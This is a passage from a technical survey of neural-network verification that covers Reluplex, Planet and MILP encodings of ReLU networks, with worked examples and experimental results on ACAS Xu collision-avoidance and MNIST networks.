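The lower bound of 0.6 on y now exceeds its upper bound of 0.4. This conflict does not depend on any earlier split, so the query is unsatisfiable.

Tightening bounds takes time, and many simplex programs do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found it worthwhile because each phase it fixes may make a split unnecessary. Their program tightened the bounds of one variable after each pivot and those of the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tightening to fix the phases of all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that would reduce the worst case from 2³⁰⁰ combinations to about 2³⁰, or roughly a billion.

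### Undoing several splits at once

If a split leads to contradictory bounds, the current case is impossible. The simplest response is to undo the latest split and try its other case, but that split may have nothing to do with the contradiction. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. Splits six, seven and eight are irrelevant, so the solver can undo all three at once and move on to the other case of split five. Otherwise it could spend a long time trying their remaining cases and reaching the same contradiction each time. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

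The appendix describes a further shortcut for nodes whose phase is almost certain. For example, if c lies between −0.001 and 2, the solver can temporarily require c ≥ 0 and treat the node as active. Any input it finds this way is a true solution, but finding none is inconclusive because a solution may still exist with c below 0.

SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, but a large network can require millions of pivots, and the numerators and denominators may become very long. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers, which are faster but round each result. Every 5,000 pivots, their program measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. The researchers acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness, so the program that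 produced the results below has a weaker guarantee than the calculus, which is sound and complete.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The appendix also contains a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the property consists of linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The proof shows that a fast verifier could quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

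Katz and colleagues translate such a formula into a network, with one input for each Boolean variable, 0 for false and 1 for true. "Not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three values are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is exactly 1, because the ReLU removes any excess. The network adds the results for its n clauses, and the query is whether the sum can be n. This is possible only if every clause is true, so answering the query solves the 3-SAT problem.

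The inputs of a verification query are real numbers, however, and linear constraints can't directly restrict them to 0 and 1. The proof tries to keep each input p within a small distance ε of 0 or 1 by computing

max(0, ε − p) + max(0, p − 1 + ε)

and requiring a result between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the handling of real values is flawed. One can see the trouble at p = 0.5, where both terms are 0, so the requirement doesn't exclude this value. Take the two clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p", which contradict each other. With p = 0.5, the values in each clause add up to 1.5, both clauses give y = 1, and the query is satisfiable although the formula is not. The repair is simple. If the query requires a result of exactly ε, with ε below one half, only p = 0 and p = 1 remain within the range from 0 to 1, and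 the rest of the construction works as intended. By Sälzer and Lange's account, Katz's group also fixed this part in a later version.

NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The 2017 proof uses a satisfying input as the proposed solution and checks it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange object that this works only if some satisfying input can be written in polynomial length, which the paper does not show. They propose using the list of ReLU phases instead. Once the phases are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so their argument also supplies the missing bound on the input. The theorem still holds despite both gaps in the original proof.

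The NP-completeness of verification implies that no algorithm solves every query in polynomial time, unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. A short counterexample always exists when the property is false, but some true properties have no short proof in any proof system unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

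The theorem does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The networks in the proof have one input for each Boolean variable, whereas those that Katz's group verified have five inputs each. A single layer of 50 ReLUs has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable phase combinations, but with five inputs at most 2,369,936 can occur, because 50 hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most that many regions. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is limited to a constant, but such a bound may not be useful in practice, since with a limit of 300 their method could still require solving 2³⁰⁰ linear programs.

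### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether Reluplex is fast enough to be useful. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft when and how to turn. Developers had built the system around a table that maps sensor measurements to advice, but the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

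The system uses seven measurements. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five are the inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
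- the intruder's speed

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The chosen output is the one with the lowest score, unlike in most classifiers, which choose the highest.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Like any finite set of tests, these left some cases untested, and the researchers hoped to cover those with proofs. Later groups used the same networks as a benchmark.

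### Eight queries against general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They arbitrarily picked two of the 45 networks and wrote eight simple queries, each about whether a given output can reach a given value. They gave every solver four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Times in seconds |
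|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | none |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | none |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |

Reluplex took 137 seconds to solve all eight queries. The researchers attribute the poor results of the SMT solvers to exact arithmetic and to the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. The researchers found from its logs that it solved these without splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it had to split.

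This is good evidence that special treatment of ReLUs helps, but the test was narrow. All eight queries were satisfiable, so a solver only had to find one suitable input for each. The comparison doesn't measure how well the solvers prove that no such input exists, which a safety proof requires. Gurobi's result also depends on the encoding, which used one very large constant for the ReLUs instead of a separate bound calculated for each node. Tjeng and colleagues, who did calculate such bounds, later reported that their MILP verifier was much faster than Reluplex.

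### Ten properties

The main experiment did include proofs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for violations of each. In the table below, each time is the total for all the networks in that row, converted from seconds. The depth is the largest number of nested splits for each network, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Result | Hours | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
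| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | proved on 1 network | 0.1 | 88,388 | 55 |
| | violated on 35 networks | 22.9 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | proved on 42 networks | 7.8 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | proved on 42 networks | 3.5 | 23,940 | 21 |
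| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 network | 5.4 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | proved on 1 network | 50.1 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network | – | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | violated on 1 network | 11.1 | 116,697 | 69 |
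| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 network | 27.7 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | proved on 1 network | 5.5 | 88,520 | 49 |

Reluplex was tested on 171 combinations of a network and a property. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The average depth in each row of the results table was between 21 and 69 splits, although every network has 300 ReLUs, so bound tightening and repairs clearly handled most ReLUs without splitting. Each proof of property 1 took about 37,000 splits and an average of 2.7 hours.

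The difficulty varied greatly with the input region. Property 7, which timed out, covers the largest region, including every angle, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Properties 3 and 4 cover small regions, and their proofs took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively.

Small regions also limit what the proofs cover. Property 3 applies to an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying towards each other at 960 feet per second or more. If they were at the same height, they would meet in less than a second. Reporting "clear of conflict" there would be a serious fault, which the proof rules out, but the proof does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away. It also covers only the network's advice. Showing that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions would require a model of how they move,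 and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing work of that kind.

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to, but the researchers reported that this behavior was later found to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the requirement. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, so if that was a turn, "clear of conflict" can receive the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Checking Property 8 revealed a real fault, an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

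### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, using five arbitrary inputs and five distances δ. In the table, "robust" means that Reluplex proved robustness, and "violated" means that it found a counterexample.

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, 135 s | violated, 239 s | violated, 24 s | robust, 609 s | robust, 57 s |
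| 2 | robust, 5,880 s | robust, 1,167 s | robust, 285 s | robust, 57 s | robust, 5 s |
| 3 | robust, 863 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 1 s |
| 4 | violated, 2 s | violated, 977 s | violated, 1,168 s | robust, 656 s | robust, 7 s |
| 5 | robust, 14,560 s | robust, 4,344 s | robust, 1,331 s | robust, 221 s | robust, 6 s |

For inputs 1 and 4, the largest safe distance lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and a binary search could narrow this range. The other three inputs are safe up to at least 0.1. Proofs became much slower as δ grew. For input 5, a tenfold increase in δ raised the time from 6 seconds to just over four hours, probably because more ReLUs can change phase in a larger box. Finding a violation, however, could get faster. For input 4, the time fell from 1,168 seconds to 2 as the box grew, since a larger box contains more violations and the search can stop at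 any of them.

All these results concern robustness around individual inputs. The Reluplex paper also defines a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce outputs that differ by at most ε. A query for it contains two copies of the network, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and because the inputs can lie anywhere in the domain, few phases are fixed in advance. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

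## Planet: SAT search over node phases guided by a linear relaxation

In Reluplex, the input c and the output h of a ReLU are separate variables, and no linear constraint connects them until the solver has determined the node's phase. Planet, which Ehlers made public in May 2017, connects them from the start with linear inequalities that hold for every true pair of values but also admit some pairs that the network cannot produce. To tighten this relaxation, a SAT solver fixes the phases of more and more nodes until no solution remains or every node has a phase. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) groups Planet with Reluplex because both search for an activation pattern (a phase for every node) under which an allowed input produces a forbidden output. Planet's relaxation often lets it discard a large group of patterns after fixing a few phases.

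Ehlers also wanted to verify networks with MaxPool nodes, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image recognition. Reluplex did not support MaxPool nodes directly. One can build them from ReLUs, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), but a node with 16 inputs then takes 15 ReLUs.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose the sum c entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the node is always active and its output h is c. If u ≤ 0, the node is always inactive and h = 0. Only a node with l < 0 < u needs an approximation.

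On a graph of h against c, the true pairs form a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A convex set that contains the bent line must therefore also contain the segment from (l, 0) to (u, u), and with it the whole triangle between the three corners. The triangle is itself convex, so no smaller convex set will do. Each of its sides gives one inequality:

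h ≥ 0, h ≥ c, h ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints are the flat and sloping pieces of the ReLU. The third is the line through the two outer corners, which rises by u over a width of u − l. Later verifiers widely adopted this triangle relaxation.

The triangle has an area of −l·u/2, which shrinks as either bound approaches zero, so narrow bounds are worth some effort. Planet gets its first bounds from interval arithmetic, which requires a known range for every network input. This is rarely a problem, since pixel values have fixed limits and developers usually scale other inputs to a standard range before training.

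In the running example, interval arithmetic puts c₁ = x in [−1, 1] and c₂ = x − 0.5 in [−1.5, 0.5]. The two triangles are

- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, h₂ ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

Under these constraints, y = h₁ − 2h₂ is largest when h₁ is as high and h₂ as low as possible. Up to x = 0.5, h₂ can be 0, so y can reach 0.5x + 0.5. Beyond that, h₂ is at least x − 0.5, so y can reach only 1.5 − 1.5x. The largest possible y is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5.

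The true maximum is 0.5, and interval arithmetic gave 1. The relaxation gives a tighter bound because both triangles share the same x, a connection that interval arithmetic loses. The remaining error comes from the first triangle, which allows h₁ = 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. Each triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of its own node, but together they are not the tightest relaxation of the network.

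### Pooling nodes

A MaxPool node with k inputs has k phases, one for each input that could be the largest. For inputs c₁, …, cₖ with lower bounds l₁, …, lₖ, Planet uses

h ≥ cᵢ for every i, and c₁ + … + cₖ ≥ h + (l₁ + … + lₖ) − max(l₁, …, lₖ).

The first part holds because the output is at least as large as every input. For the second, suppose cⱼ is the largest input, so h = cⱼ. Each other input is at least its own lower bound, so the sum of all the inputs is at least h plus all the lower bounds except lⱼ. Any input could be the largest, so Planet leaves out the largest lower bound, which gives an inequality that holds for every j.

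Ehlers calls these the tightest possible linear constraints, which is true if only the lower bounds are known. Using the upper bounds too could make them tighter. For example, if two inputs have ranges [0, 1] and [0, 2] and both currently equal 1, the true output is 1. The best convex relaxation allows an output of up to 1.5, while Planet's constraints allow up to 2.

### Using the property to tighten the bounds

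Once the relaxation is complete, Planet adds the query's constraints, such as y ≥ 0.6, and solves two linear programs per variable to minimise and maximise it. This usually gives narrower bounds. Narrower bounds make the triangles smaller, so another round may narrow the bounds further.

The new bounds hold only for inputs that satisfy the query, but Planet is looking only for such inputs. If none exist, the bounds may eventually contradict each other and settle the query. For the query f ≥ 0.6, the first round gives:

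| Variable | Interval arithmetic | After one round with y ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x (also c₁) | [−1, 1] | [0.2, 0.6] |
| c₂ | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−0.3, 0.1] |
| h₁ | [0, 1] | [0.6, 0.8] |
| h₂ | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.1] |
| y | [−1, 1] | [0.6, 0.75] |

The two lines above give the limits on x, since 0.5x + 0.5 ≥ 0.6 requires x ≥ 0.2 and 1.5 − 1.5x ≥ 0.6 requires x ≤ 0.6. Since x is now positive, the first node must be active, and h₁ = x replaces its triangle. The second node could still be in either phase, but the area of its triangle has fallen from 0.375 to 0.015.

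In the next round, y = x − 2h₂. Since h₂ ≥ 0, y is at most x, and since h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y is at most 1 − x. Together, these bounds limit y to at most 0.5. This contradicts y ≥ 0.6, so Planet can report "unsatisfiable" before the SAT solver has chosen any phases.

Without the property, the same linear programs would narrow only the range of y, to [−0.5, 0.75]. x could still take any value in [−1, 1], and neither node's phase would be fixed.

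Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, a summer-school lecture, worked through a second example, in which a node's output decides its phase before its input does. The network is

y = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₂ − x₁),

with both inputs in [0, 1], and the query is y ≥ 2.5. Interval arithmetic puts the sum entering the first ReLU in [−1, 3]. One round of tightening raises its lower bound to −0.05, which still allows both phases. But the same round gives the node's output a lower bound of 0.709, and an inactive node outputs 0, so the node must be active. With its exact equation in place, a second round raises the lower bound of the sum to 1.04 and reduces the upper bound of y from 3.585 to 3.258. The true maximum is 3. The second node remains undecided, which is the normal outcome. In the lecture, Ehlers described tightening as a preprocessing step that usually leaves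 some ReLUs for the search.

The rounds could go on for a long time with ever smaller improvements, so Ehlers stopped them once the changes to all bounds in a round added up to less than 1.0. For large networks he also set a limit of 5,000 updates, which applied only once Planet had updated every node at least three times.

Tightening isn't always the cheapest way to an answer. Suppose Planet skipped it on the 0.6 query. The first relaxation allows y = 0.75, so it cannot refute the query, and the solver has to branch on the first node:

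- If the node is inactive, h₁ = 0 and y = −2h₂, which is at most 0.
- If it is active, h₁ = x and y is at most 0.5, by the same argument as before.

Both branches are infeasible even with the second node still relaxed, so two more linear programs are enough to answer the query, whereas a round of tightening takes about ten. In a larger network, tightening can be the better choice, because a phase that Planet fixes before the search stays fixed in every branch.

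### The search loop

Planet combines two existing programs, the SAT solver MiniSat and the linear programming package GLPK. Ehlers modified MiniSat's main search procedure and used GLPK unchanged. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Planet computes bounds with interval arithmetic and tightens them with linear programs. It gives MiniSat clauses requiring exactly one phase for each ReLU and MaxPool node.
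2. MiniSat adds any new clauses one at a time, carries out unit propagation on the phases, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.
3. Planet passes the bounds through the network under the phases fixed so far and looks for further phases that they imply. If it finds any, it returns to step 2.
4. GLPK tests whether the relaxation has a solution under the fixed phases. If it has none, Planet adds a clause that rules out the conflicting phases and returns to step 2.
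5. If there is a solution and every node has a phase, Planet reports "satisfiable". Otherwise, MiniSat sets another phase variable to true and checks whether the clauses still allow a complete assignment. If they don't, it sets the variable to false. The search then returns to step 2.

If at any point no assignment satisfies all the clauses, Planet reports "unsatisfiable".

Planet passes bounds through the network before it calls GLPK, which keeps the number of linear programs down. Passing bounds takes time proportional to the network's size, far less than a call to GLPK. In an example from Ehlers, a MaxPool node takes its input from two ReLUs, and the second ReLU outputs at least 0.1. If MiniSat makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the second must be larger, which fixes the MaxPool node's phase. Inference also works backwards, as in Reluplex. If the MaxPool node must output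 at least 0.5 and one of its two ReLUs is inactive, the other must be active. Each inferred phase also tightens the relaxation that GLPK tests next.

### Elastic filtering

When GLPK finds no solution, the simplest clause would rule out only the combination of phases that MiniSat had fixed, say 40 of them. Often only a few of those phases cause the conflict, and a clause containing just those rules out more combinations. With 5 ReLU phases, it excludes one thirty-second of all possible combinations.

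Planet looks for such a short clause with elastic filtering, a method that John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published in 1991 for finding small contradictory sets of linear constraints. It works in four steps:

1. Planet loosens the constraints that came from the chosen phases by adding a slack variable for each node. For example, c ≤ 0 becomes c ≤ s, where s is the slack.
2. GLPK minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. A node with a slack of 0 can keep its phase without any loosening, at least in this solution.
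3. Planet sets the largest slack to 0, which makes that node's constraints strict again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the linear program becomes infeasible. The phases that are strict at that point contradict each other, and the new clause names only them.

The 0.6 query can illustrate this if Planet skips both the tightening and the quick inference. Suppose MiniSat starts by making the second node inactive. The relaxation still allows y = 0.75, so the search continues, and MiniSat makes the first node inactive too. Now the relaxation is infeasible. The simplest clause would be "the first node is active or the second node is active".

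With slacks, the constraints of the first node become h₁ ≤ s₁ and x ≤ s₁, and those of the second become h₂ ≤ s₂ and x − 0.5 ≤ s₂. The query requires h₁ to be at least 0.6, so s₁ must be at least 0.6. The second node needs no slack, since x = 0.2, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0 is a solution with s₂ = 0. Planet therefore sets s₁ to 0, which immediately makes the linear program infeasible. The learned clause is "the first node is active", regardless of the second node's phase. MiniSat applies it, GLPK finds that the active phase is infeasible too, and the search ends. Without filtering, the solver would have had to check the first node again with the second node active.

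The disadvantage of elastic filtering is that one conflict can require solving several linear programs. SMT solvers normally extract the reason for a conflict with less computation, but Ehlers thought their procedure less suitable here because the relaxation contains so many constraints that don't depend on any chosen phase. He based this on his experiments with the SMT solver Yices. He also reported that Planet learned much shorter clauses with elastic filtering than without it.

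### What a feasible check provides

Most checks during a search find that the relaxation still has a solution. In these checks, Planet has GLPK minimize the sum of the undecided ReLUs' outputs, plus the MaxPool outputs at a tenth of the weight. A plain feasibility test would return any solution and give the solver no other information.

The lower edge of each triangle is the true ReLU, so low outputs tend to lie on it. Ehlers calls a node tight if its value in the solution equals what the real node would output. The objective doesn't guarantee that nodes are tight, but he found that a substantial number often were. Planet combines the phases of the tight nodes with those already fixed and stores the result as a combination that is feasible in the relaxation. If MiniSat later chooses phases from this combination, Planet can skip the linear program.

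For the query f ≥ 0.4 with the original triangles, the lowest possible total is 0.4, with h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0, and x can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4. The simplex method returns a corner of the solution set, so it gives one end of this interval. At x = 0.4, both nodes are tight, so this input satisfies the query. At x = −0.2, only the second node is tight, because the first actually outputs 0 but the relaxation gives it 0.4. In that case, Planet would store only "second node inactive".

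The same solution can also yield a new clause. If the undecided ReLUs could all be inactive, their outputs would all be 0, and so would the minimum total. So if the minimum is positive, at least one of them must be active, provided the phases already fixed stay as they are. In the 0.4 query, the total is 0.4, and the clause is "the first node is active or the second node is active". With MaxPool nodes, Planet adds the clause only if each MaxPool node's value in the solution equals one of its input values.

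### Why the relaxation becomes exact

A solution of the relaxation doesn't prove that a real input exists, so Planet can justifiably report "satisfiable" only if the relaxation has become exact. Fixing a node's phase removes the error for that node. For an inactive ReLU, Planet adds h = 0 and c ≤ 0. For an active one, it needs to add only h ≤ c, because the triangle already contains h ≥ c and h ≥ 0. Together, these constraints give h = c and c ≥ 0. For a MaxPool node in the phase of input cⱼ, Planet adds h = cⱼ, and the constraints h ≥ cᵢ ensure that cⱼ is the largest input.

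When every phase is fixed, the linear program describes exactly the inputs that produce those phases, and any solution contains a real counterexample. When only some phases are fixed, infeasibility still proves that no counterexample has those phases, because the relaxation never excludes a true behaviour of the network. Each infeasible check permanently rules out at least one of the finitely many combinations of phases, so the search terminates. With exact arithmetic, Planet is therefore sound and complete.

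The preprint reverses the constraint for the active phase, giving h ≥ c instead of h ≤ c. The triangle already contains h ≥ c, so adding it would leave the "fixed" node as loose as before. On the 0.6 query, the solver could make the first node active and the second inactive, accept x = 0.5 with h₁ = 0.75, and wrongly report "satisfiable". Ehlers gives the correct direction in the MILP encoding in his 2019 lecture. The mistake is probably only in the text, since Planet's verdicts agreed with Yices's in the experiments.

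Planet uses double-precision floating-point numbers, with a fixed safety margin of 0.0001 for comparing node values and no other protection against rounding errors. Ehlers argued that this was enough for his experiments because networks trained with Caffe, the deep learning framework he used, tend not to have degenerate weights. The agreement with Yices, which calculates with arbitrary precision, supports his argument for the tested queries but does not prove that Planet's answers to other queries are correct.

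### Five hundred collision queries

For his first experiment, Ehlers trained a network to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position in two dimensions, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and each vehicle's turning rate. He generated 3,000 examples by simulation, half of them collisions, and left out near misses in which only the safety margins around the vehicles overlapped. Training is partly random, and 86 of 100 attempts produced a network that classified every example correctly.

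The network is small, but the paper and Ehlers's lecture describe it differently. The paper describes a first layer of 40 linear nodes, a layer of MaxPool nodes with four inputs each, a layer of 19 ReLUs and two ReLU outputs. The lecture lists 59 ReLUs, 19 MaxPool nodes and 2 linear nodes for the same experiment.

For each of the first 100 examples, he used binary search to find the largest distance ε at which the network is locally robust. The search started with the interval from 0 to 0.05 and stopped at a precision of 0.002, which takes five queries per example and 500 in total. The time limit was one hour per query, on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor. For comparison, he ran Yices and the MILP solver Gurobi on the same queries, once without Planet's relaxation and once with it as additional constraints. In order of overall speed, from slowest to fastest, the results were:

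| Solver | Planet's relaxation included | How it chooses phases |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | no | MILP search |
| Yices | no | SMT search |
| Yices | yes | SMT search |
| Planet | yes | SAT search with the additions above |
| Gurobi | yes | MILP search |

The times include computing the relaxation. Ehlers considered both Gurobi and Yices too slow for practical use without the relaxation, but with it Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. He left out the SMT solver Z3 because it was much slower than Yices.

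The relaxation evidently mattered most, because adding it moved Gurobi from last place to first without elastic filtering or any other part of Planet's search. But Ehlers computed the relaxation with bounds he had tightened using the property, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the triangles from that of the tighter bounds. A MILP solver also computes its own relaxation, whose quality depends on the constants in the encoding, as the next section explains.

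The value of Planet's specialised search is harder to judge. Planet spent most of its time in GLPK, a linear programming package that is less optimised than Gurobi, a commercial product. A faster package might have reversed the order of the top two. Planet did beat Yices when both had the relaxation, which could be evidence for its search, but Yices also had to calculate with arbitrary precision. Runs of Planet with individual techniques switched off would have been more informative, but Ehlers didn't report any. In 2019, Ehlers gave general advice that fits these results. Ehlers said that integer variables make a MILP hard in practice, so as much of the work as possible should be left to the linear part, and that extra linear constraints can help if they reduce the number of branches.

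The binary search could also have saved work by reusing learned clauses. The five queries for an example differ only in the size of the box around it. If a combination of phases is impossible in one box, it is impossible in every smaller box inside it, so a clause that rules it out can be reused when the box shrinks, but not when it grows. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that learned clauses remain valid for any later query on the same network whose input and output regions lie within those of the earlier one. They added such reuse to the verifier Marabou and measured speedups of up to 1.9 times on tasks that included this kind of search.

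### A network for handwritten digits

The second experiment used a network for classifying MNIST digits, a simplified version of the LeNet architecture. It has 784 input pixels, a convolutional layer of 507 nodes, 48 MaxPool nodes with 16 inputs each, a layer of 8 ReLUs and 10 ReLU outputs. For verification, the convolutional nodes are ordinary linear nodes that share weights, so they have no phases. The network classified 95.05% of the test images correctly.

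Ehlers gives the number of phase combinations as 16⁴⁸ · 2⁸ · 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁶². The product is 2²¹⁰, because 16⁴⁸ alone is 2¹⁹². The printed result would be correct if each MaxPool node had eight inputs. Ehlers also states a total of 1,341 nodes, but the listed layers add up to 1,357. The stated 9,344 connections match the listed layers. These errors don't affect the measured times.

| Query | Result | Time |
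|---|---|---|
| Any image on which "2" outscores every other digit by at least 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| The same with a lead of 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| The same with a lead of 35 | timeout | 4 h |
| The same with a lead of 50 | none exists | 4 min 41 s |
| A given "3" classified as "4", each pixel changed by at most 8% | none exists | 1 min 47 s |
| The same with changes of up to 12% | timeout | 4 h |
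| The same "3" classified as "4", changes to adjacent pixels differing by at most 5% | none exists | 9 min 2 s |

Among the first four queries, the hardest are those with an intermediate required lead. Many images have a small lead and the search needs to find only one, while even a loose relaxation can rule out a lead far above the true maximum. The largest possible lead is between 30 and 50, so a query for 35 is close to it. Gurobi with Planet's relaxation found no solution for 35 within four hours either.

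The last three queries test noise that leaves the pixels near the border unchanged. Each one checks only whether the noise can turn the 3 into a 4, so the two proofs do not rule out that the same noise could turn it into an 8. Proving full local robustness would require checking the other eight digits as well. During the query that timed out at 12%, Planet learned long clauses, each of which excludes few combinations. Ehlers took their length as a sign that the problem was difficult.

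The final query used a different noise model, meant to represent stains on scanned paper. Such stains change the brightness gradually, so the model limits the difference between the changes to neighbouring pixels, not the size of each change. In the middle of the image, about eleven steps from the fixed border, a pixel could change by roughly half of the full brightness range. Planet still completed the proof in nine minutes, although it had failed with independent changes of 12%. Ehlers concluded that a linear noise model can reduce the computation time. Planet can handle this query because it accepts any linear constraints on the inputs, whereas DLV's regions are boxes, which cannot express a limit on the difference between two pixels.

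### Limits

Ehlers described Planet as still quite fragile and prone to timeouts on difficult properties. It had no special method for choosing which node to branch on and relied on MiniSat's general rules. The choice matters in the running example, where branching on the first node refutes f ≥ 0.6 immediately in both phases, while starting with the second node leaves both of its phases feasible in the relaxation.

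Network size was a more basic obstacle. Ehlers simplified the digit network because finding a lower bound for a single variable in the original LeNet took more than 30 minutes. Each bound requires solving one linear program, and Planet solves two per node in each round before the search starts. For the 1,357 nodes of the simplified network, that is about 2,700 linear programs per round. The relaxation that shortens the search therefore takes too long to compute for a large network, at least when Planet computes every bound this way.

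Planet also works only with piecewise linear nodes. For other activation functions, Ehlers suggested training the network with them, replacing them with ReLU approximations, and then training the new network a little further. Any proof would then apply to the new network, not the original. He acknowledged that DLV did not share Planet's limit on network size, but DLV could not check general properties, and he considered that ability important.

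## MILP encodings: one 0-1 variable for each undecided ReLU

In Ehlers's tests, the commercial solver Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet once he gave it Planet's relaxation. Five other groups used commercial solvers from the start. They wrote the network and the query as one MILP and ran Gurobi or CPLEX on it. All five used essentially the same constraints for a ReLU, but they chose different constants for those constraints and gave the solver different problems, which explains much of the variation in their results.

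### Six inequalities for one ReLU

Cheng and colleagues give each ReLU a variable b, which is 1 if the node is active and 0 if it is inactive. They also need a constant M large enough that the node's input c never falls below −M and its output h never exceeds M. The ReLU then becomes six linear constraints, labelled here as in their paper.

| Label | Constraint | With b = 1 | With b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
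| 2a | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| 2b | h ≥ c | h ≥ c | h ≥ c |
| 3a | c ≤ bM | no effect | c ≤ 0 |
| 3b | c ≥ −(1 − b)M | c ≥ 0 | no effect |
| 4a | h ≤ c + (1 − b)M | h ≤ c | no effect |
| 4b | h ≤ bM | no effect | h ≤ 0 |

With b = 1, constraints 2b and 4a force h = c, and 3b requires c ≥ 0, which is the active phase. With b = 0, constraints 2a and 4b force h = 0, and 3a requires c ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase. When c = 0, b can take either value. Cheng and colleagues overlook this case in their proof, which assumes b = 1 whenever c ≥ 0, but the error is harmless because h = 0 either way.

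Constraints 3a and 3b are redundant. Combining 2b with 4b gives c ≤ h ≤ bM, which implies 3a, and combining 2a with 4a similarly implies 3b. Lomuscio and Maganti use only the other four constraints and swap the meanings of 0 and 1, as do Dutta and colleagues. Fischetti and Jo write c as h − s, where h and s are its positive and negative parts, and require one of the two to be 0. CPLEX accepts this condition directly and can convert it into inequalities of the same kind.

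If M is too small, the encoding is unsound. With M = 0.4 for the first node of the running example, constraint 3a would limit x to 0.4, and the solver would wrongly report that f cannot reach 0.45.

### How a large M weakens the relaxation

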